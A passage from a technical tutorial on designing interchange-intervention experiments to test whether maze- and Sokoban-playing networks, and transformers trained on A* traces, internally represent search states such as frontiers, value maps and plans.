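When a patch from a random donor fails, the researcher can look for the cause by making the two mazes more alike. The first step is to give the donor the base's start position and run the test again. If the patch still fails, the start position probably wasn't the cause, and the next step is to give the donor the base's layout too. Mini and colleagues used a regression on three distances, such as the number of steps between the decision square and the cheese, to predict whether the unmodified mouse would reach the cheese,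 with an average accuracy of 82.4%. The researcher could also use this kind of regression to check whether failed patches are more common in mazes with long routes or with the cheese far from the corner.

Some failures may have nothing to do with the hypothesis. When the experimenters copied 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the other 117 still came from a run with the cheese in its original place. The later layers then received evidence of cheese in two places, which never happened in training. A commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* asked whether the method could include swaps that should change the behaviour. A co-author thought this might be a good idea, but warned that such swaps could push a network so far from its normal states that a correct explanation would fail the test.

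Random pairing seems workable in language models. Muratore and Mathis trained a method to find the activations that carry a variable, using prompts paired at random within groups of comparable prompts. On the MIB benchmark, it performed on par with an established method that learns from curated pairs, given the same amount of data and training. MIB fixes the partner of every input so that different methods are tested on the same pairs. A maze researcher can combine random pairing with a fixed test by drawing the source mazes at random once and publishing the list.

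## Handmade levels with two known routes

In most of the tests so far, success is a single move, which a disrupted network will sometimes make by luck. A researcher can set a much stricter test by designing a level with exactly two routes to the goal, one short and one long. A competent network takes the short route, so an intervention meant to make it plan the long one succeeds only if the network walks the entire long route. Ten random moves match a given ten-step route about once in a million attempts.

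That figure makes the design look better than it is, because a trained network doesn't move at random. Once something has pushed it off the short route, it may follow the long one just because it has learned to solve levels, so one early choice can determine the whole trajectory. A full route does show that the patch didn't leave the network unable to finish, but the researcher has to run a control to find out how often an arbitrary disturbance produces the long route.

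### Steering an agent in Sokoban

Thomas Bush and colleagues built levels of this kind for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3% of unseen ones.

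Bush and colleagues guessed that the network plans square by square, and trained probes for two *square-level concepts*. The first is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto a square. The second is the direction it will next push a box off the square. Each concept can also take the value NEVER. The correct labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level.

Each probe learns one vector of 32 weights, $w_k$, for every value $k$ of a concept. To write a value into the network's plan, the experimenters added its vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at one square:

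$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The handmade levels come in two sets. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option.

At every step, the experimenters added the NEVER vector to all the squares of the short route. They also added a direction at one square, either the first square of the long path or the starting square of the box, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They added nothing to the rest of the long route, so the network had to compute it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

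Bush and colleagues drew 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200. The rotations guard against a bias towards one direction, but eight versions of a design are not eight independent levels. These are the success rates by layer, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones, with one standard deviation:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
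|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained probes outperform the random ones in every case, but the random ones do surprisingly well. Random vectors of similar size sent the agent down the long path in an average of 27.8% of Agent-Shortcut levels. The standard deviation across the five success rates was 37.9 points, which is only possible if at least one random vector worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors likely work because disturbing every square of the short route can steer the network away from that route without representing "never", and the agent then takes the only other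 route.

Another experiment supports this reading. When the experimenters left out the NEVER vectors and added only directions, success rates fell in both sets of levels, but much further in the Agent-Shortcut ones. The high Agent-Shortcut rates therefore depend heavily on blocking the short path. The 80.6% success rate for Box-Shortcut levels at layer 3 is lower than any Agent-Shortcut rate, but it is arguably the best evidence in the table, because using random vectors there succeeded only 4.1% of the time.

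### The same levels as base and source

Bush and colleagues intervened by adding vectors that a probe had learned from many ordinary levels, which leaves the original activations in place. An interchange intervention would instead replace those activations with ones copied from a run on another maze.

Two-route levels would nevertheless make good pairs. The base has both routes open, and the source is the same level with the short route closed. Here is a small version, a worked example rather than a published experiment, in which the numbers are distances to the goal:

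```
        base                        source

  3 --- 2 --- 1 --- 0       5 --- 6 --- 7     0
  |                 |       |                 |
  4 --- 3 --- 2 --- 1       4 --- 3 --- 2 --- 1
```

If the base starts at the top left, the algorithm goes right three times. When the source's value map replaces the base's own, the value to the right is 6 and the value below is 4, so the algorithm goes down, right three times and up. The counterfactual answer is this complete five-move route, which a competent network would not produce in the base without the patch.

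If the source also starts at the top left, this is the source's own route, and a whole-layer swap passes the test for the reason given earlier for minimal pairs. Starting the source at the cell marked 7 avoids that. The source's first move is then left, which leads into a wall in the base, so "no effect" now predicts right, "copied move" predicts left, and "copied map" predicts down.

Moving the source's start again can distinguish a value map from a plan of the kind Bush and colleagues decoded. A plan covers only the squares the agent intends to use. If the source starts at the 2 in the bottom row, its plan goes right and up to the goal and does not include the top left corner. Its value map still covers that corner, so patching it in makes the agent in the base run move down.

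The network receives the base as input again at every step, so it may replace whatever the researcher has put in. Bush and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their NEVER vectors at each step. Some of their other examples, run for a different purpose, show what can happen without repetition. In five handmade levels, they added a wall during the run to block the route the agent planned to push a box along, and in five others they removed a wall to open a better route.

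Removing a wall halfway through a run amounts to an interchange of the whole recurrent state, because the state comes from the maze with the wall and the input now comes from the maze without it. The decoded plan switched to the new shorter route in three of the five levels and stayed with the old one in two. Adding a wall instead made the old plan impossible, and the network found another in all five levels.

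Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. Ten examples picked for illustration suggest that a plan copied once into a base with a better route open will sometimes last and sometimes not, though they can't show how often. A researcher who copies the plan only once could therefore mistake a transfer that worked but was later overwritten for one that failed. Decoding the plan after each step would distinguish the two.

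### Where the plan sits on the grid

To copy a plan for one route, a designer needs to know which activations belong to which squares. In Bush and colleagues' network, the 32 activations at a square are nearly enough to read off the plan for that square. For box pushes at layer 2, probes given only those activations had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 over the five possible values. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised this only to 0.95. Probes given the board instead of the activations scored 0.25 with one square and 0.52 with all nine.

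In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained network with the same architecture and found that they could read future moves from particular channels without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which carry the routes of the boxes, of the agent, or both. Erasing what these channels remembered from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

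The chains described earlier, one forward from a box and one backward from its target, grow through *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that pass activity from one square to the next. When a route hits a wall or other obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative values there back along the route, which erases its last steps and lets an alternative grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 512 levels. They found squares where a planned move had faded next to a negative value and made that value positive. This stopped the move from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

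So part of the state that shapes a route is stored at squares outside the route. If a designer closes the short route in the source and copies only the open squares, the patch omits the negative values at the new wall, and the base network may rebuild its short route. The patch should also include the altered wall square.

The channels also don't line up exactly with the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many are shifted by a square or two, and by different amounts, so a patch covering only the corridor's squares could miss part of the plan. Rotating a level by 90 degrees turns pushes to the right into pushes up or down, which other channels represent with other shifts. The list of activations to copy for one version of a level may therefore be wrong for the other seven.

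Short-term channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square, the later box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has gone, then passes to a short-term one. Replacing only the short-term channels therefore leaves the base's later moves in place.

Taufeeque and colleagues also came close to transplanting a plan. They made a level in which a box has two routes to its target, 13 and 7 squares long, and wrote an unfinished version of each into the network's starting state. With two squares missing from each, the network completed both and kept the longer one. With three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it kept the shorter. In ordinary play the network usually takes shorter routes, apparently because they are completed first, not because it compares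 lengths.

This is one level, and the state was written by hand rather than copied from a run. Still, it shows a problem for two-route pairs, because a hypothesis that the network always picks the shortest route would have given the wrong counterfactual answer here, even with the plan in the right place. The result of a swap may also depend on how far the source's plan had grown when the researcher saved it.

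### Few levels, and unlike the training levels

One objection to handmade levels is that there are few of them and they look nothing like the network's training levels. Their designer has removed most of what makes ordinary Sokoban hard. The network might handle such simplified levels in an unusual way, or the designer might unintentionally draw levels on which the intervention works.

Bush and colleagues partly answer this with additional experiments. They varied the strength of the added vectors and the number of squares on the long route that received one. Very weak and very strong vectors both worked less well, possibly because weak ones fail to change the plan and strong ones push the network into states it never normally enters. They also repeated the test on three other networks, including one without recurrence, and could steer all three, although two needed vectors four times as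 strong.

The most useful addition is a third set of 200 levels, called Cutoff levels, also made from 25 designs. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The tempting first push puts the near box on its target but seals the corridor. The agent fails all 200 levels when it acts at once, but solves most of them if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Adding the right vectors let it solve levels without the extra time. These levels complement the two-route levels well because the intervention has to improve the agent's play, which is harder to do by accident than causing a detour.

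At layer 2, a vector for the agent's path into the corridor was very effective, while a vector for the push of the near box did no better than a random one. At layer 3, the push vector worked much better than the path vector. A designer who tried only one layer and one concept could easily have concluded that the network had no plan that could be steered.

But the Cutoff levels are handmade too, as are the levels used for the other networks. These experiments make it less likely that the original result was a fluke of one setting or one network, but they don't answer the objection that handmade levels are unfamiliar to the network. A better answer is that the probes learned their vectors from 3,000 episodes on ordinary levels. If the network represented its plans differently in handmade levels, those vectors should have failed there.

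Taufeeque and colleagues tested ordinary levels. Across 10,000 moves, they edited the path channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels for box and agent movement together produced the chosen action in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the channels for agent movement produced it in 53.2%, partly because those channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box. These results largely remove the worry that such plans matter only in artificial levels. However, the experiment measures one move at a time, so it doesn't test control over a whole route, which was the reason for using handmade levels.

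According to the same paper, slightly changing the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to the best solution. Anyone drawing levels by hand should therefore run the unmodified network on every version of every level and keep only those where it takes the short route. It may also be possible to avoid drawing levels. A program could search the 900,000 training levels, or unseen ones from the same collection, for cases where a box has exactly two routes of different lengths. These levels would be messier, but the network can play them, and the prediction would still be a whole route.

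## Which edit changes which part of the search state

The two mazes in a pair can differ only in their goal, start or walls. The difference has to change the part of the search state that the researcher wants to swap. Otherwise, the patch copies in what the base already contains.

### Deriving the dependencies

The goal affects breadth-first search only when the search finds it and stops. Moving the start changes the frontier immediately. Changing a wall affects the frontier only once the search expands a cell beside that wall. In the plus-shaped maze with the start at W2, the search expands W2, W1, J, N1 and then E1, so a new wall between E1 and E2 has no effect before the fifth expansion. That wall would also cut E2 off from the maze, so wall edits need some care. Depth-first search follows one branch until it has to back up, but it depends on the goal, start and walls in the same way.

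A breadth-first search can also grow outward from the goal. Its frontier then depends on the goal and the walls, and the start affects only when the search stops. A finished value map depends only on the goal and the walls.

A* is a search from the start that uses the goal throughout. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, give the standard definition, in which the search always expands the frontier cell with the smallest value of

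$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|.$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and the heuristic $h(n)$ estimates the remaining distance by ignoring the walls. In the plus-shaped maze with the start at J and the goal at E2, E1 has $f = 1 + 1 = 2$, while N1, S1 and W1 have $f = 1 + 3 = 4$. With the goal at N2, N1 has $f = 2$ and the other three have $f = 4$. After one expansion, the frontier contains the same four cells for both goals, but with different priorities. After two expansions, the frontiers also contain different cells, because A* has expanded E1 in one maze and N1 in the other. Breadth-first search would have expanded N1 in both mazes.

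Bidirectional search runs one breadth-first search from the start and another from the goal until they meet. Each search depends on the endpoint it begins from, and the other endpoint affects only when it stops. The Sokoban network comes closest to this among the networks discussed so far, because its chains of planned moves grow both forward from boxes and backward from targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives qualitative evidence of growth in both directions, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies the weights that start the two kinds of chain.

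Most of those weights feed both kinds of chain into the same channels, so copying a whole channel from a level with a moved target copies both halves of the search. To swap only the target's half, a researcher would have to copy just the squares near the target, before the chains meet.

Dead-end filling closes any cell that has only one exit and is neither the start nor the goal, and repeats until only the route remains. Moving the start or the goal changes which cells it closes.

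| Search state | Move the goal | Move the start | Alter a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first or depth-first frontier from the start | Affects only when the search stops | Changes | Changes once the search reaches the wall |
| Breadth-first frontier from the goal | Changes | Affects only when the search stops | Changes once the search reaches the wall |
| Finished value map | Changes | No change | Changes wherever the distance to the goal changes |
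| A* frontier | Changes priorities, then usually cells | Changes | Changes once the search reaches the wall |
| Bidirectional search, start half | Affects only when the search stops | Changes | Changes once this half reaches the wall |
| Bidirectional search, goal half | Changes | Affects only when the search stops | Changes once this half reaches the wall |
| Cells closed by dead-end filling | Changes | Changes | Changes |

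### One goal edit in a published maze

"Changes" in the table means that the state can change, not that every edit of that kind changes all of it. An 8×8 loop-free maze in *Library of Layers (LoL)* shows the difference. Its start is in row 3, column 6, and its goal is in row 8, column 2. The published breadth-first trace lists 33 cells, ending with the goal, and 14 of them are on the route. Near its end, the route reaches a fork in the bottom row, with the goal three steps to the west and the bottom right corner three steps to the east.

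Suppose the source is the same maze with its goal moved to that corner. Nobody has reported this experiment, but the effects on each algorithm follow from the published layout:

- Breadth-first search from the start discovers the same cells in the same order. It stops one cell sooner, because the corner is 32nd on the list.
- A* expands the same first two cells. Its third is to the west for the original goal and to the east for the corner.
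- The value map changes in 37 of the 64 cells. The fork is equally far from both goals, so it keeps its value, as do the 26 cells that can reach either goal only through it.

The start and both of its neighbours keep their values, so the mouse or model would go south on its first move with or without a patch of the whole map. The predicted answer changes only at the fork, so the test has to start there or compare whole routes.

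### Pairs that copy identical content

In the plus-shaped maze, both runs start at J, with the goal at N2 in the base and E2 in the source. After two expansions, breadth-first search has the frontier E1, S1, W1, N2 in both mazes. If some activations hold this frontier, copying them from source to base should change nothing, and the network should still go north. But it would also still go north if the copied activations didn't affect the move, so this pair can't show that they hold a frontier.

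The pair still helps distinguish between hypotheses. If the activations hold a value map, the patched network should go east, so an eastward turn would rule out their holding only a forward frontier. A move north would count against the value map but give the frontier little support. Positive evidence of a frontier requires a pair with different starts and a prediction of what the base run will do with a frontier from elsewhere. If the activations hold a value map, however, a pair that differs only in its start copies identical content.

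*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for causal models in general. It looks for the minimum-cost intervention on which two models' outputs differ, whereas work on counterfactual explanations looks for the smallest input change that flips one model's output. A researcher with two candidate algorithms needs a change on which their outputs differ, and the smallest edit that changes the route may not provide one.

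Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built such pairs for language models. The base lists who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and asks what Tim loves. The source lists Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea, and asks about Ann. The experimenters copied the model's state at the last word from the source into the base. Each hypothesis about that state predicts a different answer:

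| What the state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the person in the list (second) | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

On lists of 20 people, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Earlier support for a purely positional mechanism had come mostly from short lists. Because "pie" is also the source's own answer, the patch may have carried a finished answer instead of a pointer, as with maze pairs that differ only in the goal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out this ambiguity and address it with a further experiment.

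### The state at the patched step

Two searches can differ at one step and agree at the next. Let both runs use the plus-shaped maze with the goal at E2, but start the base at W2 and the source at S2. These are the breadth-first frontiers:

| Expansions | Base, start at W2 | Source, start at S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1 | S1 |
| 2 | J | J |
| 3 | N1, E1, S1 | N1, E1, W1 |

After two expansions, the frontier is J in both runs even though the mazes have different starts, so swapping it changes nothing. The visited sets still differ, and J's parent is W1 in one run and S1 in the other. A researcher therefore has to compare the specific part of the state that the patch copies, at the step where the patch copies it.

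Comparing the states at the end of each run can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose breadth-first search starts at J. If the goal is N2, the search finds it on the second expansion and ends with the frontier E1, S1, W1, N2. If the goal is E2, the search finds it on the third expansion and ends with S1, W1, N2, E2. The frontiers differ only because the second search ran one step longer, but the difference can make the frontier seem to depend on the goal. A network with a fixed number of layers may not stop early, in which case its forward frontier need not depend on the goal even at the end.

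In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal at one of its leaves. It solved 99.7% of unseen trees. They hypothesized that the model starts at the goal and moves up one level per layer, so that the output of the attention head in layer $\ell$ encodes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. For each layer, they paired two trees that shared this node and copied the head's output from one to the other. Two trees whose goals have the same grandparent but different parents can therefore be paired at layer 3 but not at layer 2.

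The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers did not fit the description. The test was causal scrubbing, which a head with no effect on the model's output would also have passed. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that the sixth layer's head doesn't make its usual step up the tree when the root is only four edges above the goal. The start of the path therefore affects when the climb ends, as the table shows for a search from the goal. The match with mazes is not exact, because a breadth-first search from a maze's goal usually branches, while the climb never does, since each node in these trees has only one parent.

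A network's "step" can be a position in its output rather than a layer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that makes the same climb by outputting one node at a time. In an unfamiliar network, the researcher may have to try several ways of matching the network's steps to the algorithm's, and should compare the states again for each one.

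### Filters for mazes and pairs

On many mazes, different search algorithms behave almost identically. *Library of Layers* therefore filtered its mazes before training on them. As mentioned earlier, it required a solution of at least 12 cells and required breadth-first search to expand at least three cells outside that solution. It also required depth-first search to backtrack at least once and each algorithm to have only one possible trace. Without the backtracking condition, depth-first search could go straight to the goal and look like an algorithm that had been given the route. The trace condition prevents differences caused by ties from being mistaken for differences between algorithms.

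These settings are a good starting point, but they don't determine how A* or bidirectional search behaves. They also leave many steps at which the frontier has few cells to copy in a swap. In the example maze above, breadth-first search has only two cells in its frontier after 19 of its 29 expansions, and never more than four.

This is partly due to the maze generator. *Library of Layers* used mazes generated by recursive backtracking, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that this method tends to produce long corridors with few branches. Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls at random between unconnected regions, produces more short dead ends. Wilson's algorithm, which adds random walks with their loops removed, is equally likely to produce any loop-free maze.

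Switching to a generator whose mazes branch more is risky if the network never trained on such mazes. A model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, 54.0% of mazes made by recursive backtracking, and none of the cave-like ones, which can contain loops. It is safer to generate many mazes with the training generator and keep the few that branch at the right step.

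The next filter applies to pairs, and a program can run it before touching the network:

1. Run every candidate algorithm on the base and the source up to the patched step.
2. Discard the pair if the state under test is the same in both, unless the purpose is to check a prediction of no change.
3. Make the swap in each algorithm, finish the base run, and record the answer.
4. Keep the pair if the algorithms give different answers, and if the answer for the hypothesis under test also differs from the original answers of the base and source.

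*Library of Layers* may also offer a way to check the pairs. Its network selects the order in which it applies its layers, and it learned five maze algorithms. When the experimenters forced the layer order associated with one algorithm, the network produced that algorithm's trace with nearly 100% accuracy. A researcher could run the same pairs under forced breadth-first search and forced A*, and see whether the test distinguishes the two algorithms. The researcher would still need to find the activations that hold the search state, because the order in which the network lists cells doesn't show where the frontier is stored.

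### Search state written out as tokens

Some models write their search state into their output, so researchers know where to find at least one copy of it. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers to write out an A* search before giving the route. In the traces, "create" means that a cell enters the frontier, and "close" means that it moves to the closed (or visited) set. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, its cost from the start and its heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal.

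One published example is a 3×3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). The last column below shows a hand calculation for the same maze with the goal moved to (1, 1).

| Entry | Cost from start | Estimate, goal at (1, 0) | Estimate, goal at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| create (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| close (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| create (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| close (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
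| create (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| create (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the goal changes every estimate and none of the costs. Moving the start would change the costs of most cells, but not their estimates. Moving the goal also changes which cell A* closes next. With the original goal, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a total of 3, and A* closes (0, 0) because of the tie-breaking rule. With the new goal, (1, 1) has the smaller total, so A* closes it first.

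Models trained on traces with a fixed tie-breaking rule are better suited to swapping these entries than Searchformer is. Lehnert and colleagues trained some models on such traces and others on traces with random ties. A fixed rule gives each maze one correct trace, and with enough training data the models reproduced it exactly in over 90% of test mazes. Searchformer no longer imitates A*, so A* can't supply the counterfactual answer. After three rounds of fine-tuning on its own shorter solutions to Sokoban puzzles, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

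It is also uncertain whether such models use the traces they write. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters on A* traces for 30×30 mazes, and replayed each model's output to check that every step was legal. On mazes generated by Lehnert and colleagues' method, the model gave a valid route in 56.2% of cases, and only 81.1% of those routes came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues report a similar mismatch in the original Searchformer. They then trained another model on the same mazes, but paired each maze with a trace from an unrelated one. This model gave a valid route in 89.1% of cases, although none of its traces was valid.

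This is good evidence that a model can benefit from writing a trace without using it as a search. But a model trained on the correct traces might still depend on them, and only an intervention on that model can show whether it does.

A simple test in the 3×3 maze would be to let the model write the first six entries for the original goal, then replace the estimates for (0, 0) and (1, 1) with those from the other run. If the model uses its trace as A* would, it should close (1, 1) next and reach the original goal through that cell, a route that is not the answer to either maze. If the model still goes through (0, 0), the written estimates did not determine its choice.

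## Changing walls without leaving the family of mazes the network knows

Moving the goal doesn't change the walls, so the result is usually a maze that the generator could have produced. Walls are harder to edit. A loop-free maze has exactly enough passages to join all its cells. Opening another passage creates a loop, which gives some cells two routes between them, and closing one splits the maze into two parts with no route between them. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) deliberately adds one wall to a loop-free maze to separate it into two components. A value map then has no distances in the part without the goal.

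Loops can make a network less accurate even when the goal is still reachable. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two published networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, that draw the whole route through a maze. Both were trained on loop-free mazes of 9×9 squares and solved every test maze of that kind. Their accuracy fell quickly once the mazes contained loops, and running the networks for longer didn't help.

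It is fairly clear that DT-Net fails because it behaves like dead-end filling. On about 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, mistakes included. Dead-end filling never closes a cell on a loop, because every such cell has at least two exits, so the whole loop stays in the answer, along with any corridor leading to it. Opening a wall far from the route can therefore change this network's answer even if the shortest route stays the same.

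A researcher who trains the network can include loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues found that opening each wall with a probability of 1% greatly improved accuracy, although this puts a loop in only about 15% of mazes of this size. But the networks trained on loops did worse on mazes larger than those in training, and their behaviour was harder to match to any algorithm. Retraining also produces a different network from the one the researcher may have wanted to study.

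### Rooms and passages in Procgen

The mouse-and-cheese maze comes from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes, which range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. If rows and columns count from 0, squares with two even coordinates are always open and act as rooms, while squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. Only squares with one even and one odd coordinate vary, and each is either a passage or a wall between two rooms.

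| Squares in a 25×25 maze | Number | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms (both coordinates even) | 13 × 13 = 169 | 169 |
| Possible passages (one even, one odd) | 2 × 13 × 12 = 312 | 168 |
| Fixed walls (both coordinates odd) | 12 × 12 = 144 | 0 |

Joining 169 rooms without a loop takes exactly 168 passages. A program that flips a random square breaks the pattern about half the time, because 313 of the 625 squares are rooms or fixed walls. Flipping one of the other 312 keeps the pattern but leaves 167 or 169 passages, so it either cuts the maze in two or makes a loop. If the two mazes used for channel 121 differed in only one square, they can't both have joined all the rooms without a loop.

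A trained network could rely on such regularities. A room on the edge of the maze, but not in a corner, has three possible exits. If walls block two of them, the third must be open, and the network could learn to treat it as open whatever the image shows there. Nobody has shown that the mouse network does this, but an edit that breaks the rule would make its behaviour hard to interpret.

### Edge exchange

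The way around the problem is to change two passages at once. An *edge exchange* opens one passage and closes another on the loop this creates:

1. Choose two neighbouring rooms with a wall between them.
2. Find the one path that already joins them.
3. Open the wall, which turns that path into a loop.
4. Close any one passage on the original path.
5. Search outward from the goal to confirm that every room is still reachable, and record the new value map.

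The maze stays connected because the rooms on either side of the closed passage can still reach each other the other way round the loop. It has no loops left because closing the passage broke the only one.

Here is an example worked by hand, not a reported experiment. Nine rooms form a 3×3 grid, with a, b, c in the top row, d, e, f in the middle and g, h, i at the bottom. The goal is i. The exchange opens b-e and closes e-f:

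```
      original                  edited

  8 --- 7 --- 6            6 --- 5 --- 6
              |                  |     |
  3 --- 4 --- 5            3 --- 4     7
  |                        |
  2 --- 1 --- 0            2 --- 1 --- 0
```

The distance from room a falls from 8 to 6 and the distance from b falls from 7 to 5, while the distance from f rises from 5 to 7. The distances from the other six rooms stay the same. The best move at b changes from right to down.

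Closing e-f cut off a, b, c and f from their old route, so only those four distances could have changed. Room c's distance is still 6 because its new route is as long as its old one, but its best move has changed from down to left. Comparing the two value maps room by room would miss this change, so the researcher should compare the moves as well.

### The tie beside the new passage

Suppose the edited maze is the source, the original is the base, and the base run starts at b. The patch changes the value map, but the base keeps its own walls. The algorithm therefore compares a 6 on the left with a 6 on the right, because the lower value, 4, is at e, behind a wall. The counterfactual answer is a tie, even though b looked like the obvious starting cell because its best move differs between the two mazes.

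The tie results from the edit itself. In the edited maze, all four rooms that lost their old route now reach the goal through b, so b is the closest of them. Each of b's open neighbours in the original maze is one of those rooms and is exactly one step further from the goal than b. The same happens at the corresponding room in every edge exchange, unless the opened and closed passages meet there. The room's exits in the base tie if there are several, and the move is forced if there is only one.

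Swapping the roles of base and source doesn't rescue b. These are the first moves for the three rooms where the exchange changes the correct answer:

| Start | Original maze, own map | Original maze, edited map | Edited maze, own map | Edited maze, original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Right | Tie (left or right) | Down | Down |
| c | Down | Left | Left | Down |
| f | Left | Left | Up | Up |

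Only c gives a single new answer in both directions. It lies between b and f on the loop and touches neither altered passage, so it has the same exits in both mazes. Any room in that position works, which suggests choosing exchanges with at least one room between the two altered passages on the side that lost its route. A program can discard the other starts.

Starting the source at f as well distinguishes the three possibilities. With the original as base and its run starting at c, the first move should be down if the patch has no effect, up if it copies a move, and left if it copies the map. Only this first move should count, because after moving left to b, the algorithm reaches the tie anyway, unless later updates have already overwritten the copied map.

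In Procgen, the passages between rooms are squares too, so the move from f depends on whether the algorithm compares rooms or squares. The square between e and f is wall in the edited maze, so the source's map has no distance for it. An algorithm that compares rooms goes left from f, because e has the value 4. An algorithm that compares squares finds no value on the left and goes up. The researcher has to specify which algorithm the hypothesis refers to, or start at c, where both go left.

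Starting at c has its own drawback for networks like DT-Net, which were trained only on mazes whose start has exactly one exit. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. In a larger maze, the start can instead be a dead end whose corridor joins the loop at a suitable room, and the test is which way the route turns there. The altered passages should also be kept away from the start, since opening a passage beside a dead end gives the dead end a second exit.

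### Loop-free but unlike the training mazes

A loop-free maze can still be one that the training generator would rarely or never produce. How to avoid such mazes depends on the generator.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, train networks to find the minimum spanning tree of a weighted graph, the loop-free set of edges that joins all points at the lowest total weight. If they lower the weight of an unused edge far enough, it enters the tree, the heaviest edge on the resulting loop leaves, and all other edges stay as they were. Their subject is graphs rather than mazes, but a maze generated by Kruskal's algorithm is such a tree with random weights. A researcher can therefore generate a maze, save the weights, redraw one of them at random and build the maze again. The second maze follows the generator's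 distribution exactly and differs from the first by at most one edge exchange.

For mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, it is enough to open a random wall and close a random old passage on the loop this creates. The reverse exchange uses the same loop and is equally likely, so the mazes stay uniformly distributed. This simpler method would slightly distort the distribution of Kruskal mazes, which Valmeekam and colleagues describe as not perfectly uniform.

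Recursive backtracking needs more care. The generator never backs out of a room that still has an unvisited neighbour, and an exchange can produce a maze that breaks this rule. In the example, the generator could draw the original maze starting from a and the edited one starting from i. But suppose the researcher opens b-e and closes b-c instead of e-f. Three arms now leave e, and any two of them contain neighbouring rooms separated by a wall. The generator could never have drawn this maze, because wherever it started, it would have gone through one of those walls into another arm before backing out to e.

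One odd junction among 169 rooms may not matter to a network. As with handmade levels, the researcher can run the unmodified network first and keep the pair only if it solves both mazes. This is worth doing even for edits that can't affect the answer. Dong and Qin joined a second graph to the first by a single edge, which cannot change any of the correct answers for the first graph. A network with good accuracy still changed at least one of its predictions for the first graph in 53.3–65.9% of the graphs it had solved perfectly. Those graphs were much larger than its training graphs, but with small graphs, the predictions changed in only 2.91% of pairs.

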